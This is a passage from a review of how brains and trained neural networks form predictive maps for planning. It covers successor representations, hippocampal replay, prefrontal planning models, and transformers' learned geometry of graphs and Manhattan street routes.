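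A better test of prediction is whether firing follows changes in an animal's habits. Bennett and colleagues compared 147 subicular cells with fields next to walls across two sessions in the same box. When an animal ran more in one direction along the wall in the second session, the field tended to shift the opposite way, as on the one-way track. The correlation was small but reliable, at −0.22. In CA1 it was −0.11 across 105 cells and not significant. The difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the regions differ.

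Other comparisons do separate the models. Bennett and colleagues measured how well each model reproduced the overall pattern of similarities between different parts of the recorded firing maps. For the subiculum, successor features scored 0.89, plain place fields scored 0.79, and successor features trained on random paths, with no preference for walls, scored 0.85. For CA1, successor features scored 0.85, which was not significantly different from the 0.81 for place fields or the 0.87 for successor features trained on random paths. These data therefore give no reason to prefer the predictive-map theory to plain spatial coding in CA1, the region for which Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed it. However, Bennett and colleagues built all their successor features from place fields, and they cite work by Lee and colleagues in which features built from boundary signals described CA1 better.

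Bennett and colleagues also estimated how far ahead each region's map reaches. They sampled the paths about ten times a second, and a discount of γ per sample corresponds to a time horizon of

$$\tau=-\frac{\Delta t}{\ln\gamma}$$

where $\Delta t$ is 0.1 seconds. The best fit for most subicular cells was near γ = 0.995, a horizon of about 20 seconds. For CA1 it was near 0.9, or about one second. This makes a large difference to planning. A place the animal will reach in ten seconds keeps about 0.6 of its weight in the subicular map, but less than a ten-thousandth in the CA1 map. A table as short-sighted as CA1's could hardly tell a rat which way to turn for food several rooms away.

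The short horizon also makes the locked-door result less surprising. A rat covers perhaps 20 centimetres in one second, so locking a door should affect only cells very close to it. Duvelle and colleagues looked that close to the doors and found no change, so the short horizon reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Their experiment would be worth repeating in the subiculum, where a 20-second map should change much more when a door locks. The animals in Bennett's data were exploring without a goal, and it is not known whether the two horizons stay the same when an animal is heading towards one.

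### Does the brain favour what comes next?

The theory also applies to things other than places. Schapiro and colleagues showed people a long series of abstract images, ordered by a random walk through a network with tightly linked clusters. Hippocampal activity was more similar for images from the same cluster, which tend to have the same successors. In another experiment, people moved around a virtual city where teleporters linked some distant locations. Hippocampal activity became more similar for objects that were close in travel time, even after the researchers controlled for spatial distance. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced both results with an SR. But items that follow one another also occur together, so a brain that only linked items by co-occurrence would give similar results.

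If a person has often seen A, B, C and D in that order, then seeing B alone should call up only the later items, C and D, according to the SR, but also the earlier item, A, according to co-occurrence. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, tested this with 35 people in a brain scanner. Each person saw four dots flash in quick succession at fixed places on a screen, more than 500 times, and had to notice when the last dot came slightly late. Occasionally, only one of the dots appeared.

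The researchers first looked at the primary visual cortex, where each part of the visual field has its own patch. When a single dot appeared, the patches for the dots that normally followed it were more active than the patches for the dots that normally preceded it. An SR fitted this activity better than a co-occurrence model, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.028). The hippocampus has no such layout, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the eight possible positions from its activity. The classifier was right only 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but its output also showed more evidence of later dots than of earlier ones.

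This is good evidence that the activity represents upcoming dots, but weaker evidence for an SR in particular. The fitted discount in visual cortex was 0.14, so each further step had only about a seventh of the strength of the one before. A simple link from each dot to the next would predict nearly the same activity. Everyone watched one fixed sequence and made no choices, so the experiment could not show whether the map depends on a person's habits. People with stronger forward activity were no better at the task.

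### Choices after a distant change

Behavioural experiments can test for an SR without neural recordings, because an SR fails in ways that other methods do not. An agent that relies on an SR should adapt to *reward revaluation*, in which a new reward appears on a familiar path, but not to *policy revaluation*, in which the new reward lies on a path the agent habitually neglected, or *transition revaluation*, in which the layout changes.

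Momennejad and colleagues tested for a successor representation (SR) in people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants first learned which starting points led to which rewards. Either the rewards or the transitions then changed, and participants saw the change only from partway along the route before choosing from the beginning again. They adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which neither a pure model-free learner nor a standard planner would do. But they had some success with changed transitions, where a plain SR should have none. This suggested a mixture, such as an SR combined with some planning or an SR partly updated by replay.

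Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran an extended version online with 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at risky levels. The setting was either a virtual bar, where participants collected drinks, or an apartment, where they looked for hidden cash. Each of the five conditions used a new environment of ten states. Participants made 24 trips from the first state, taking each path once in the first four. They then made nine trips from the middle, where something had changed. Finally, they chose five more times from the first state, without learning whether they were right.

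The odds of switching to the new best path were 25 times higher after a change of reward than after a change of transitions. Light drinkers in the apartment were no more likely to switch after a change of transitions than in a control condition that gave them no reason to switch. These results suggest an SR. But people did as well at policy revaluation, where an SR based on their own habits should have failed, as they did at reward revaluation. Musial and colleagues checked whether participants had practised the neglected path while learning. Participants had almost never taken it, and those who took it more did no better on the test.

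| Method | New reward on a familiar path | New reward on a neglected path | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | fails | fails | fails |
| SR of the person's own habits | adapts | fails | fails |
| SR of random choices | adapts | adapts | fails |
| Planner | adapts | adapts | adapts |
| Planner that learns transitions slowly | adapts | adapts | mostly fails |
| People in Musial's study | adapted | adapted | mostly failed |

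Two methods match what people did. One is an SR for random choices, which gives every path equal weight. The four forced trips might have encouraged people to form this SR, though the one-step learning rule could not build it from a single trip along each path. People would have had to update a whole path at once, or learn the one-step model first and convert it into an SR table. The other method is a planner that learns new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly.

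Musial and colleagues lean towards the SR. A version of it that kept only the entries for a few important states fitted people's choices somewhat better than the slow-learning planner did, and both fitted better when combined with some model-free learning. People also chose faster after changed transitions (about 550 milliseconds) than after changed rewards (about 600), although a planner would have had at least as much to work out. The difference in speed is weak evidence, since people who just repeat an old choice will also be quick. Musial and colleagues had planned to test the slow-learning planner, but they turned to the SR for random choices only after seeing the results, and they say the data cannot clearly decide between the two. They propose giving people more trips from the middle of the maze, because the planner would gradually learn the new transitions and start to choose correctly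 from the beginning of the maze, while the SR would not.

The researchers had expected heavy drinkers to rely more on an SR, which they saw as a subtle kind of habit, but found no such difference. Both groups relied less on map-like knowledge and more on model-free learning in the bar than in the apartment. So the mixture of methods people use varies with the setting, and a result from one task may not carry over to another.

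Mazes with moving barriers are a different kind of test, because an animal can learn about each change as it goes. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) built a square arena from 100 removable floor sections. Nine rats looked for chocolate milk at a fixed spot in the real arena, and 18 people looked for a hidden star in a virtual copy. The researchers removed sections to make 25 layouts, and each rat and person had ten attempts at each layout, from different starting points. The rats and people took similar routes.

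de Cothi and colleagues then led three simulated agents along each real path and calculated how likely each agent would have been to make the same moves. The SR agent gave the best match on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The planner came second overall and the model-free agent last. This may seem odd, given that a changed layout is just what an SR handles badly. But the SR agent kept learning during the ten attempts, and after a few of them it avoided the dead ends. The planner was, if anything, too good. It reached the goal more often than the rats or the people did in the first attempts at a new layout.

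Both species were thus less efficient than a perfect planner. The SR could explain this, but a planner that looked only a few steps ahead might also take routes like these. Early in each new layout, people's paths also had some features of planning, which fits a mixture of the SR and planning better than either method alone.

### How exploration shapes the map

If the map depends on habits, animals that explore in different ways should later learn at different speeds, as they did in Karn and Munn's experiment. Rats that finished each exploration at the future food spot learned fastest. Menezes and colleagues describe a second experiment, by Sutherland and Linggard, in which rats had to find a platform hidden under water. Before training, one group spent time on the platform in its correct place, a second spent time on it in a wrong place, and a third visited only a different pool. The first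 group learned fastest. The second was slower than the third at first but soon overtook it.

Menezes and colleagues simulated these designs with a neural network that learns an SR. The agents explored for 50 trials without a reward, then had 50 trials with one. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future goal did better than agents that had explored at random, headed for the wrong place or not explored at all. One-way doors, like those in some of Tolman's mazes, also helped by keeping the agents from turning back.

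The simulations show that an SR is enough to produce such differences, but the rats may have had another reason to behave this way. In Karn and Munn's best group, reaching the food spot ended the trial, and being taken out of the maze may itself have been a reward. A model-free learner would then already have been partly trained. The platform may also have been a reward, because it let the rats rest from swimming, and this could have taught the second group to head for the wrong place. That would explain their slow start but not why they then overtook the newcomers, which suggests that they had learned something about the pool itself. Menezes and colleagues also helped the simulation along with an assumption. Where exploration ended at a set place, they had the network rehearse staying there, to imitate the time that real animals spend confined in a goal box, and this gives that place extra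 weight in the map.

### From activity to choice

The best-supported findings hold whether or not the SR is the right formula. Past movement and the order of events shape activity in and around the hippocampus, so cells there represent more than the animal's current position. When people learn of a change partway along a route, they adapt much better to a change in rewards than to a change in transitions, which means they rely on something they worked out earlier.

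The evidence so far is consistent with the further claims that cells store the SR's entries and that the brain multiplies them by rewards to make choices, but it does not establish either. Duvelle's rats used knowledge about the doors that did not appear in their CA1 place fields, and the forward activity in Ekman's study had no measurable link with performance. None of the experiments changed the supposed map to see whether choices changed with it. If researchers could make cells in the subiculum fire as though one corridor led to another, and a rat then turned towards the wrong corridor for food, that would be much stronger evidence that the map guides choices than any match between firing patterns and a formula.

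## What do brains add to the map when they plan?

To get somewhere with a map, an animal must also represent its goal, then use the map and the goal to work out what to do next. The most studied candidate for this process is hippocampal activity in which place cells fire one after another, as though the animal were travelling along a route it is not currently taking.

### Replay and theta sequences

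A rat that walks down a corridor passes through a series of place fields, and its place cells fire in that order. When it stops to eat or rest, the same cells often fire in sequence again within about a tenth of a second, which is called *replay*. Replay can run forwards or backwards, begin where the rat is or far away, and join pieces of routes into a path the rat has never taken in one go. *Theta sequences* occur while the rat is moving. Within a single cycle of the theta rhythm, which repeats about 7 to 12 times a second in rodents, place cells can fire in an order that runs from the rat's position to places ahead of it.

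Researchers read both kinds of sequence with a decoder. They record where each cell fires as the rat explores, then calculate which place best matches a few milliseconds of activity.

A replayed sequence that ends at the food could equally be a plan or part of storing a memory. If it is a plan, it should come before the rat's choice and have some regular relation to it. The rat need not take the replayed path, since it might consider a route and reject it. The sequences should also change when the goal or the layout changes. The best evidence would be an experiment that changed the rat's choice by altering the content of a sequence.

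### Routes to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 neurons at once in four rats. The rats looked for liquid chocolate in an open arena, two metres square, with 36 wells. They had to alternate between finding an unpredictable well and returning to a Home well, which moved only overnight. For the first 19 trials of a day, each return to Home started from a different well, so the rats could not repeat a route.

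The recordings contained 2,028 replays, lasting 104 milliseconds on average. When a rat was away from Home, its replays ended there more often than at any other well. They matched the path it was about to take much better than the path it had just taken, even during those first 19 trials. When the rat then went somewhere other than Home, the replays matched the path to that place, and Home appeared in them less. A general bias in the hippocampus toward rewarded places would not explain this last result.

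Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, changed the layout as well as the goal. Before each session they placed transparent barriers in six of 12 slots, chosen at random from 924 possible arrangements. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions, so they had many earlier layouts they could confuse with the current one. The researchers scored how well the replays in a session ran alongside the barriers rather than through them, then scored the same replays against each of the other 923 arrangements. In 27 of 31 sessions, the true arrangement scored higher than at least 95% of the alternatives.

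Meanwhile, most of the place code stayed the same. From one session to the next, the cells' combined activity was stable at 87% of the locations compared, while individual cells were stable in 58% of comparisons. The cells that changed tended to do so near a barrier that had moved, and they went back to their old fields when the barrier was put back. This helps explain why Duvelle's locked doors had no visible effect on the rats' place fields. Knowledge of which places connect may lie in the order in which place cells can activate each other, which a map of each cell's firing rate would not show.

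A simpler explanation for the replays going around the barriers is still possible. The rats also had to run around them, so replays pieced together from runs in that session would do the same. Such replays would combine old steps in new ways, which is a weaker ability than working out a detour before trying it.

Theta sequences can also point to a goal. The Honeycomb maze separates the direction a rat faces, the direction it moves and the direction of its goal. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* reports that theta sequences in this maze pointed towards the remembered goal regardless of the other two directions, and that the effect was stronger before correct choices. Sequences that alternate between two options are harder to interpret. In the model in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*,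 this kind of alternation results from how the hippocampus decodes its input from the entorhinal cortex, so it need not mean that the rat is comparing the options.

### Replay that does not predict the choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues found almost no relation between replay in rats and their next choice (*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, 2021). Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards from that arm, the reward moved without warning. Before every choice, the rat had to wait at a port in the centre for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it ample time to replay its options.

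The rats did replay distant arms while they waited, but mostly not the arms that would have helped them plan. They replayed the arm rewarded in the previous round about twice as often as an ordinary arm, and its replay stayed unusually common for at least two more rounds, even though the rats stopped choosing that arm within a few trials. Replay of the arm a rat was about to enter was only slightly more common than chance, and not in every rat. It occurred less than once per trial on average.

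Errors provide a sharper test, because if replay guided the choice, rats should have replayed the correct arm less before going to a wrong one. Three of the four rats showed no such difference, and the fourth replayed the correct arm more before errors. Replaying the previous goal also didn't make a rat more or less likely to go there, which counts against the idea that replay served as a warning. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories of places where the rat has been well rewarded or that it has not visited lately.

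They also suggest that this could explain the earlier result, because rats had been rewarded repeatedly at Home. In their own maze, replay of the current goal increased as rewards accumulated at that goal. But repeated reward does not explain why replays in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena followed the rat's path when it was going somewhere other than Home. It also does not explain an earlier experiment by Singer and colleagues, described in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*. Once the rats in that experiment knew the task well, forward replay just before a choice favoured the correct path over the incorrect one.

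The tasks differed in how much route planning they required. A rat in the arena had to find a route from a new starting point, whereas a rat in the eight-arm maze only had to remember which arm was rewarded, since the way into each arm was obvious. So replay may help a rat find routes without being how it decides where to go. Neither experiment can confirm this, because neither interfered with replay. Pfeiffer and Foster cite work in which disrupting sharp-wave ripples, the fast oscillations that usually accompany replay, impaired rats' working memory. That work shows that some activity during ripples matters, but the disruption blocked this activity whichever route it depicted. The disruption may also have missed some replay, since *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) later reported replay without ripples.

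### Which memories are worth replaying?

An agent can also use replay to prepare for choices that are still some way off. Russek's SR-Dyna agent did this with steps drawn at random, which is wasteful, because most steps teach it nothing new. Reinforcement learning theory supplies a rule for choosing better. The worth of replaying a remembered step, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, is

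$$\text{priority}(s,a)=\text{gain}(s,a)\times\text{need}(s)$$

The *gain* is the extra reward the agent would collect on each visit to $s$ because the replay changed what it does there. For an agent that always takes its best option, a replay that leaves the choice unchanged has no gain. The *need* is the entry for $s$ in the current state's row of the SR.

In the same small maze, with 5 at X and a newly discovered 10 at Y, replaying the step from B to Y teaches the agent that this turn is worth 9. If the agent kept its old habit of turning that way one time in ten, a visit to B would be worth only 0.9, so the gain is 8.1. If the agent is back at the start and expects to go to B on half its walks, the need is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the priority is about 3.6. Once B is worth more than A, the step from the start to B also has a gain, so the next memory worth replaying is one step further back.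 In simulations, reverse replay therefore follows a surprising reward, while forward replay, which the need term favours, comes before a run. Rats on a straight track show the same pattern.

The rule shares a weakness with the SR. An agent whose habit never took it to B would give B a need of zero, so it would never correct its mistake. The rule also doesn't specify how a brain could find the best memory to replay, since calculating the gain already requires working out what the replay would change.

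Replay under this rule need not predict the next choice, so the rule can explain some of the results from the eight-arm maze. But the rule does not easily explain why the rats kept replaying the previous goal for so long. They had already stopped going there, so further replay should have had little gain, and they were not going to return soon, so the need was low too. Perhaps every old goal was worth remembering because the reward kept moving, but that brings the explanation close to the memory account.

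### Maps assembled from parts

Replay might instead help to build the map. An SR has to be learned by moving through each new environment, even one that contains familiar things, such as walls and food, in a new arrangement. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hippocampus assembles a map from reusable parts. The entorhinal cortex and hippocampus contain *vector cells*, which fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from a wall, an object or a reward, in any room. A place cell could bind these signals to a location and so store, for example, that food is three steps north of it.

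Bakermans and colleagues trained networks to give the best move for each location, using either the location alone or the vectors to walls and rewards. Both worked in the training environment. In a new arrangement, only the network with vectors gave good moves without further learning, even when it had to get around several walls. It had already learned in training how to move when a wall stood between it and a reward, so it did not need to compare routes.

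This moves the work earlier, because the agent must store the right vectors at every location. Walking to each location would be slow, but replay could store the vectors while the animal sits still, by tracking the vector to a new reward or wall along an imagined path. An agent that had recorded the walls before it found a reward could take the best route the first time it reached the far side of a wall, much as Tolman's rats did after their first meal.

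If the proposal is right, replay should create new place fields. In two sets of recordings, Bakermans and colleagues found that replays starting from a newly discovered landmark preceded new or stronger firing at distant places. When the landmark moved, a new field appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position. Replay that builds a map this way would be useful for planning without any particular connection to the animal's next move.

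### Where the goal comes in

If one map serves many goals, the current goal has to come from outside the map. In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 23 people to look for effects of the current goal. Each person learned two virtual zoos, which had the same nine animals arranged differently along the arms of a cross. A cue then showed a starting animal and a goal animal, and the person planned the four moves between them.

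While people were planning, activity patterns in the hippocampus were more alike for routes that ended at the same animal than for routes that began at the same animal. The difference was modest (p = 0.03, without correction for multiple comparisons). An SR predicts the opposite, because it gives more weight to states that come sooner. Routes to a shared goal also looked more alike within one zoo than between the two, which suggests that the effect was more than a response to seeing the same picture in the cue. A plain SR learned from wandering around the zoo would not change with the goal, so something must have adjusted the map's activity for each trip.

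The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is the usual candidate. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* found that sequences of hippocampal activity in the three seconds before animals set off differed according to the destination. Recordings alone cannot show that the prefrontal cortex is necessary, so Lee, Cho and Jo destroyed part of it for their 2026 paper, *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*.

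Rats swam in a round pool to find a hidden platform, which moved 27 degrees around a circle after each trial, always in the same direction. Intact rats learned to head for where it would be next. Eleven rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex took longer to find the platform than 13 control rats from the second day on, while 11 rats with damage to the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex did about as well as the controls. The impaired rats swam as fast as the others, visited the platform's previous position as often, and had no trouble when the platform stayed in one place all day.

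So the damage spared the rats' memory for places but disrupted their use of it to predict a new place. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rats may have failed to learn the rule rather than to apply it. The pool also had no obstacles, so a rat that knew where the platform would be could swim straight to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex helps supply the goal than that it works out the route.

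### All the steps at once

Replay passes through one place at a time, but the prefrontal cortex can represent a whole series of steps together. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from monkeys that steered a cursor through a maze with a joystick. Before the cursor moved, prefrontal neurons represented all the steps of the plan at the same time. For example, some were active if the first move would be to the right, and others if the second would be to the left.

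In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) explain how a network with this kind of code could find a plan as well as hold one. Their network, the *spacetime attractor*, has a separate group of neurons for each future time, and each group has one neuron for each place. One neuron stands for being at the pharmacy after two moves, for example, and another for being there after three. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and tends to return to after a small disturbance, and in this network each such pattern represents a whole route.

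The connections between one group and the next copy the layout of the environment. Let $A(j\to i)$ be 1 if the agent can move from place $j$ to place $i$, and 0 otherwise. $R(i,t)$ is the reward for being at place $i$ after $t$ moves, which reaches the network as an input, and β sets how strongly reward counts. When the network has settled, the firing rate $f(i,t)$ of the neuron for place $i$ at time $t$ is proportional to the product of three factors:

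$$f(i,t)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta R(i,t)\big)\times\text{before}(i,t)\times\text{after}(i,t)$$

$$\text{before}(i,t)=\sum_{j}f(j,t-1)\,A(j\to i),\qquad\text{after}(i,t)=\sum_{k}f(k,t+1)\,A(i\to k)$$

The first factor favours rewarding places. The second and third are support from places where the agent could be one move earlier and one move later. Inhibition keeps the total activity in each group constant, so more activity for one place at a given moment means less for the others. A strong input fixes the group for the present at the agent's actual location.

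The first two moves in the small maze are enough to show how this works. After one move the agent can be at A or B, and after two at C, Y or Z. Suppose that the reward is at Y and its input multiplies the activity of Y's neuron by 8. A and B start out equal, and the two groups then update in turn:

| Round | C, two moves ahead | Y, two moves ahead | Z, two moves ahead | A, one move ahead | B, one move ahead |
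|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

B and Y support each other's activity because B leads to Y, and they outcompete the route through A at both times at once. The agent reads its next move from the group for one move ahead and goes to B. Its old habit of turning towards Y only one time in ten doesn't affect this choice, because $A$ records which moves are possible, not how often the agent makes them. In the full model, all the groups change gradually and together, and β is high enough for a reward of 1 to multiply activity by about 8,000. After each move, the pattern shifts along by one group, so the agent can follow the rest of the plan without recomputing it.

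The network isn't guaranteed to settle on the best route. When two paths are equally good, its noise determines which one it settles on. Jensen and colleagues also found that a network that started close to a longer path settled on it, although from a neutral start it reliably chose the shorter one.

### Four tasks and what trained networks learned

Separate groups are useful because they can receive separate goals. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for two hours after that needs a plan that puts them in the right place at each time. An SR cannot provide this because it adds up visits over time. In the table for the small maze, A's entry for X and B's entry for Z are both 0.81, even though X is two moves from A and Z is only one move from B.

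Jensen and colleagues compared three agents on four navigation tasks:

| Task | Model-free agent | SR agent | Spacetime attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal never moves | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| The goal moves between trials | does poorly | succeeds | succeeds |
| The goal moves during a trial | does poorly | does poorly | succeeds |
| Every place has a different reward at each moment | does poorly | does poorly | succeeds |

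In the third task, the SR agent averaged the reward over the places the goal would pass through and failed to meet the goal at the right time. The fourth task sometimes required the agent to give up an immediate reward for a better one later. An SR could use combinations of place and time as its states, but its table would be much larger and would still depend on a policy.

It would be easy to design a network by hand that wins at tasks chosen to suit it, so Jensen and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, on the fourth task. They showed each network the best action at each step, and penalised high activity and large weights. They did not train the networks to represent later steps, but linear decoders could still read the agent's future locations from the networks' activity, even when the agent's current location was absent from the decoders'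 training data.

The researchers worked out which directions in the activity represented each place at each time. The connections between these directions from one time to the next correlated at 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for the layouts of other mazes. When the researchers pushed the activity weakly towards one location on a second-best path, little changed. A stronger push switched the whole plan to that path, including the steps they had not pushed. When they stopped pushing, the trained network returned to the better path, but the hand-built network stayed on the second-best one.

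Every training example showed these networks the best action, so they were not pure predictors of whatever an agent does. The task also removed the information about rewards before the agent moved, so a network had to hold either the rewards or a plan in its activity. Networks trained on a single fixed goal or a moving goal did not reliably learn to represent the future in this way, and they failed on the fourth task. Networks seem to develop this solution when simpler ones do not work. It also requires a large network, because it needs a neuron, or some equivalent, for every combination of place and time. Networks with too few units never learned the task.

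A network with fixed connections can plan in more than one maze. Networks that trained on a new layout in every trial, with the walls given as an input, did nearly as well. They represented future moves rather than future places. Their weights thus held all the moves that might be possible, and the input for each wall suppressed the moves that would go through it.

### Planning without a tour of the options

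Whether the prefrontal cortex works like this is still unknown. Jensen and colleagues say that existing data cannot test the theory directly. They propose stimulating neurons that represent a place three moves ahead to see whether the animal goes there in three moves. Shabani, Muysers and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex*, trained mice to turn left or right according to a smell. They found rapid sequences of activity when the mice reached the reward but none while the mice were sniffing, and they infer that such sequences are more likely to evaluate outcomes than to plan. The lack of sequences during sniffing does not count against a spacetime attractor, which represents all the steps together and so would not produce a sequence while it plans. The groups of cells that fired together during sniffing did differ according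 to the arm the mouse would choose, but this could be a response to the smell, and a single left or right turn needs little planning.

The biology separates the map, the goal and the plan, which the phrase "the brain plans with a map" treats as one thing. The rats with prefrontal damage remembered where the platform had been but did not head for where it would be next, so knowledge of places can survive without the signal that turns it into a new goal. In the barrier maze, the sequences rerouted while most of the place code stayed the same, so the process that links places into sequences can change without a new set of places. The spacetime attractor separates all three completely, because the layout is in the connections, the goal is an input, and the plan is the activity that results from both.

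Jensen and colleagues contrast their model with search, by which they mean trying out one path after another. The model still searches in this report's broader sense, because several routes compete simultaneously before the agent acts. A researcher who looked only for imagined step-by-step journeys would miss this kind of search.

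## Do networks trained only to predict form maps of reachable states?

Next-token prediction directly trains a network only on single steps, such as which street corner tends to follow another. A planner needs more, because its goal is usually many steps away. Researchers have looked inside trained networks to see whether they combine their knowledge of single steps into something like a map. The most detailed evidence comes from artificial graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, and from taxi rides through Manhattan.

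### Two ways to memorise a graph

A language model gives every token an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose each token stands for a railway station, and the model must learn which stations are neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe two ways it could do this.

In *associative memory*, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, and a separate matrix $W$ holds the links. Writing $\Phi(u)$ for the embedding of station $u$, the model's score for $v$ as the neighbour of $u$ is

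$$\text{score}(u,v)=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{\text{links }(a,b)}\Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^{\top}$$

If the labels all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the score is 1 for every stored link and 0 for every other pair. The matrix is then a lookup table. Two stations on the same line that are not neighbours score 0, the same as two stations in different countries.

In *geometric memory*, the embeddings do the work themselves:

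$$\text{score}(u,v)=\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

The model has to arrange the embeddings so that neighbours point in similar directions. As a result, stations a few stops apart also end up fairly close, even if they never appeared together in training. These are idealised cases, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that real transformers mix the two.

### Which line leads there?

They tested the difference on a *path-star graph*, in which thousands of paths start from one central node and never meet again. The model receives the last node on one path and must write out the route to it from the centre. The first step is hard because the model must pick one path out of thousands. The rest is easy, since each later node has only one neighbour further out.

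The training data contained pairs of neighbouring stations from the whole graph and routes to three quarters of the last stations. In the strictest version, the researchers trained the model on only the first stop of each route, so that the later stops could not help it. They then tested it on the remaining lines, which it had seen only as pairs of neighbouring stations. On graphs of up to 50,000 stations, transformers chose the right first stop with an accuracy of up to 100%. With 10,000 lines, a guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. Mamba, a type of sequence model without the transformer's attention mechanism, also succeeded.

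This should be very hard to learn with associative memory. Before producing its first word, the model would have to look up the station before the last one, then the one before that, and so on back to the terminus. Training feedback depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a chain of lookups with one mistake scores as badly as one that is wrong throughout. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with the length of the line.

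When stations on the same line have similar embeddings, the model can choose the right first stop with one comparison instead of following the whole chain. Suppose stations on one line have embeddings near (1, 0) and stations on another have embeddings near (0, 1). The last station on the first line is at (0.9, 0.1), and the two possible first stops are at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The dot product with the last station is 0.74 for the first stop on the right line and 0.18 for the other, so the model needs only to choose the larger score, however long the line is. An agent with an SR saves computation in the same way, by comparing stored numbers that already reflect many steps. Success on this task is therefore evidence that the network has a map and can use it, but not that it searches.

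The embeddings had the structure this explanation requires. In embedding space, the last station on a line was closer to the first station on its own line than to the first stations on other lines, including for the test lines. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. They regard this as preliminary evidence, since nobody has proved that associative memory can't solve the task.

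### A map from single links

To check whether practice at finding routes had forced the network to build the map, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on the links alone. The same geometry appeared, and it was considerably stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. They then took a transformer that had learned only the links and fine-tuned it on the first stops of some lines. It reached high accuracy on the first stops of the other lines.

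This is the nearest equivalent in a network to Tolman's unfed rats, which learned the maze before they had any use for it. But accuracy peaked and then collapsed during further fine-tuning, probably because the new training damaged the stored links. Judging the network by its peak accuracy makes the result look better than it is, though luck could hardly explain a high score with so many lines to choose from. In their main experiments, the researchers avoided the problem by mixing links and routes throughout training.

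On the large graphs, a model also needed to learn links in both directions to choose the right line. A model that learned only outward links failed to write routes in either direction. One that learned only inward links could trace some routes back to the terminus, which takes no planning, but could not find the way out. Language models have a related weakness. After learning that A is followed by B, they often cannot say what comes before B. On small graphs, however, a geometry formed even when the model learned links in only one direction, so on the large graphs the missing links may have impaired the model's ability to use a map rather than to form one.

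The reason a map forms is only partly understood. In a simpler network with only an embedding layer, the researchers traced the geometry to the graph's smoothest eigenvectors, which are patterns that change little from one point to the next. As in an SR, these patterns dominate once many steps are combined, so a network that keeps mainly these patterns gains information about distant points even though it trained only on neighbours. The network did this even with 100 numbers per embedding, far more than the number of points in the graph, so a lack of space did not force it to compress.

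This does not explain why a deeper network, which could use a lookup table, builds a map instead. The table is easier to learn, taking two training steps on small graphs compared with roughly a hundred for the map. For graphs with about as many links as points, the table is also about as compact as the map. Training does not always produce a map. With larger random starting values and a low learning rate, one small network memorised a ring of points purely by association.

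The path-finding results cover a narrow range of graphs. When every station after the first stop had two branches, the transformer still did better than chance, but the task was much harder if all the test routes lay in parts of the graph where it had not been trained to find routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that earlier models trained only on paths could not find new ones, and suggest that training on single links may explain why the transformer succeeded. Whether facts in ordinary text produce the same geometry is an open question, because text rarely presents them as clean pairs.

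### Manhattan from the outside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their street graph had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Unlike a star of separate lines, it required a choice at nearly every intersection. Each journey began with its origin and destination, followed by a list of moves such as north or south-east. The list didn't name the intersections along the way, so the model had to work out its position from the moves.

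One model was trained on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three scored very well on the usual tests. Nearly every move they ranked first was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

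Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy, and illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

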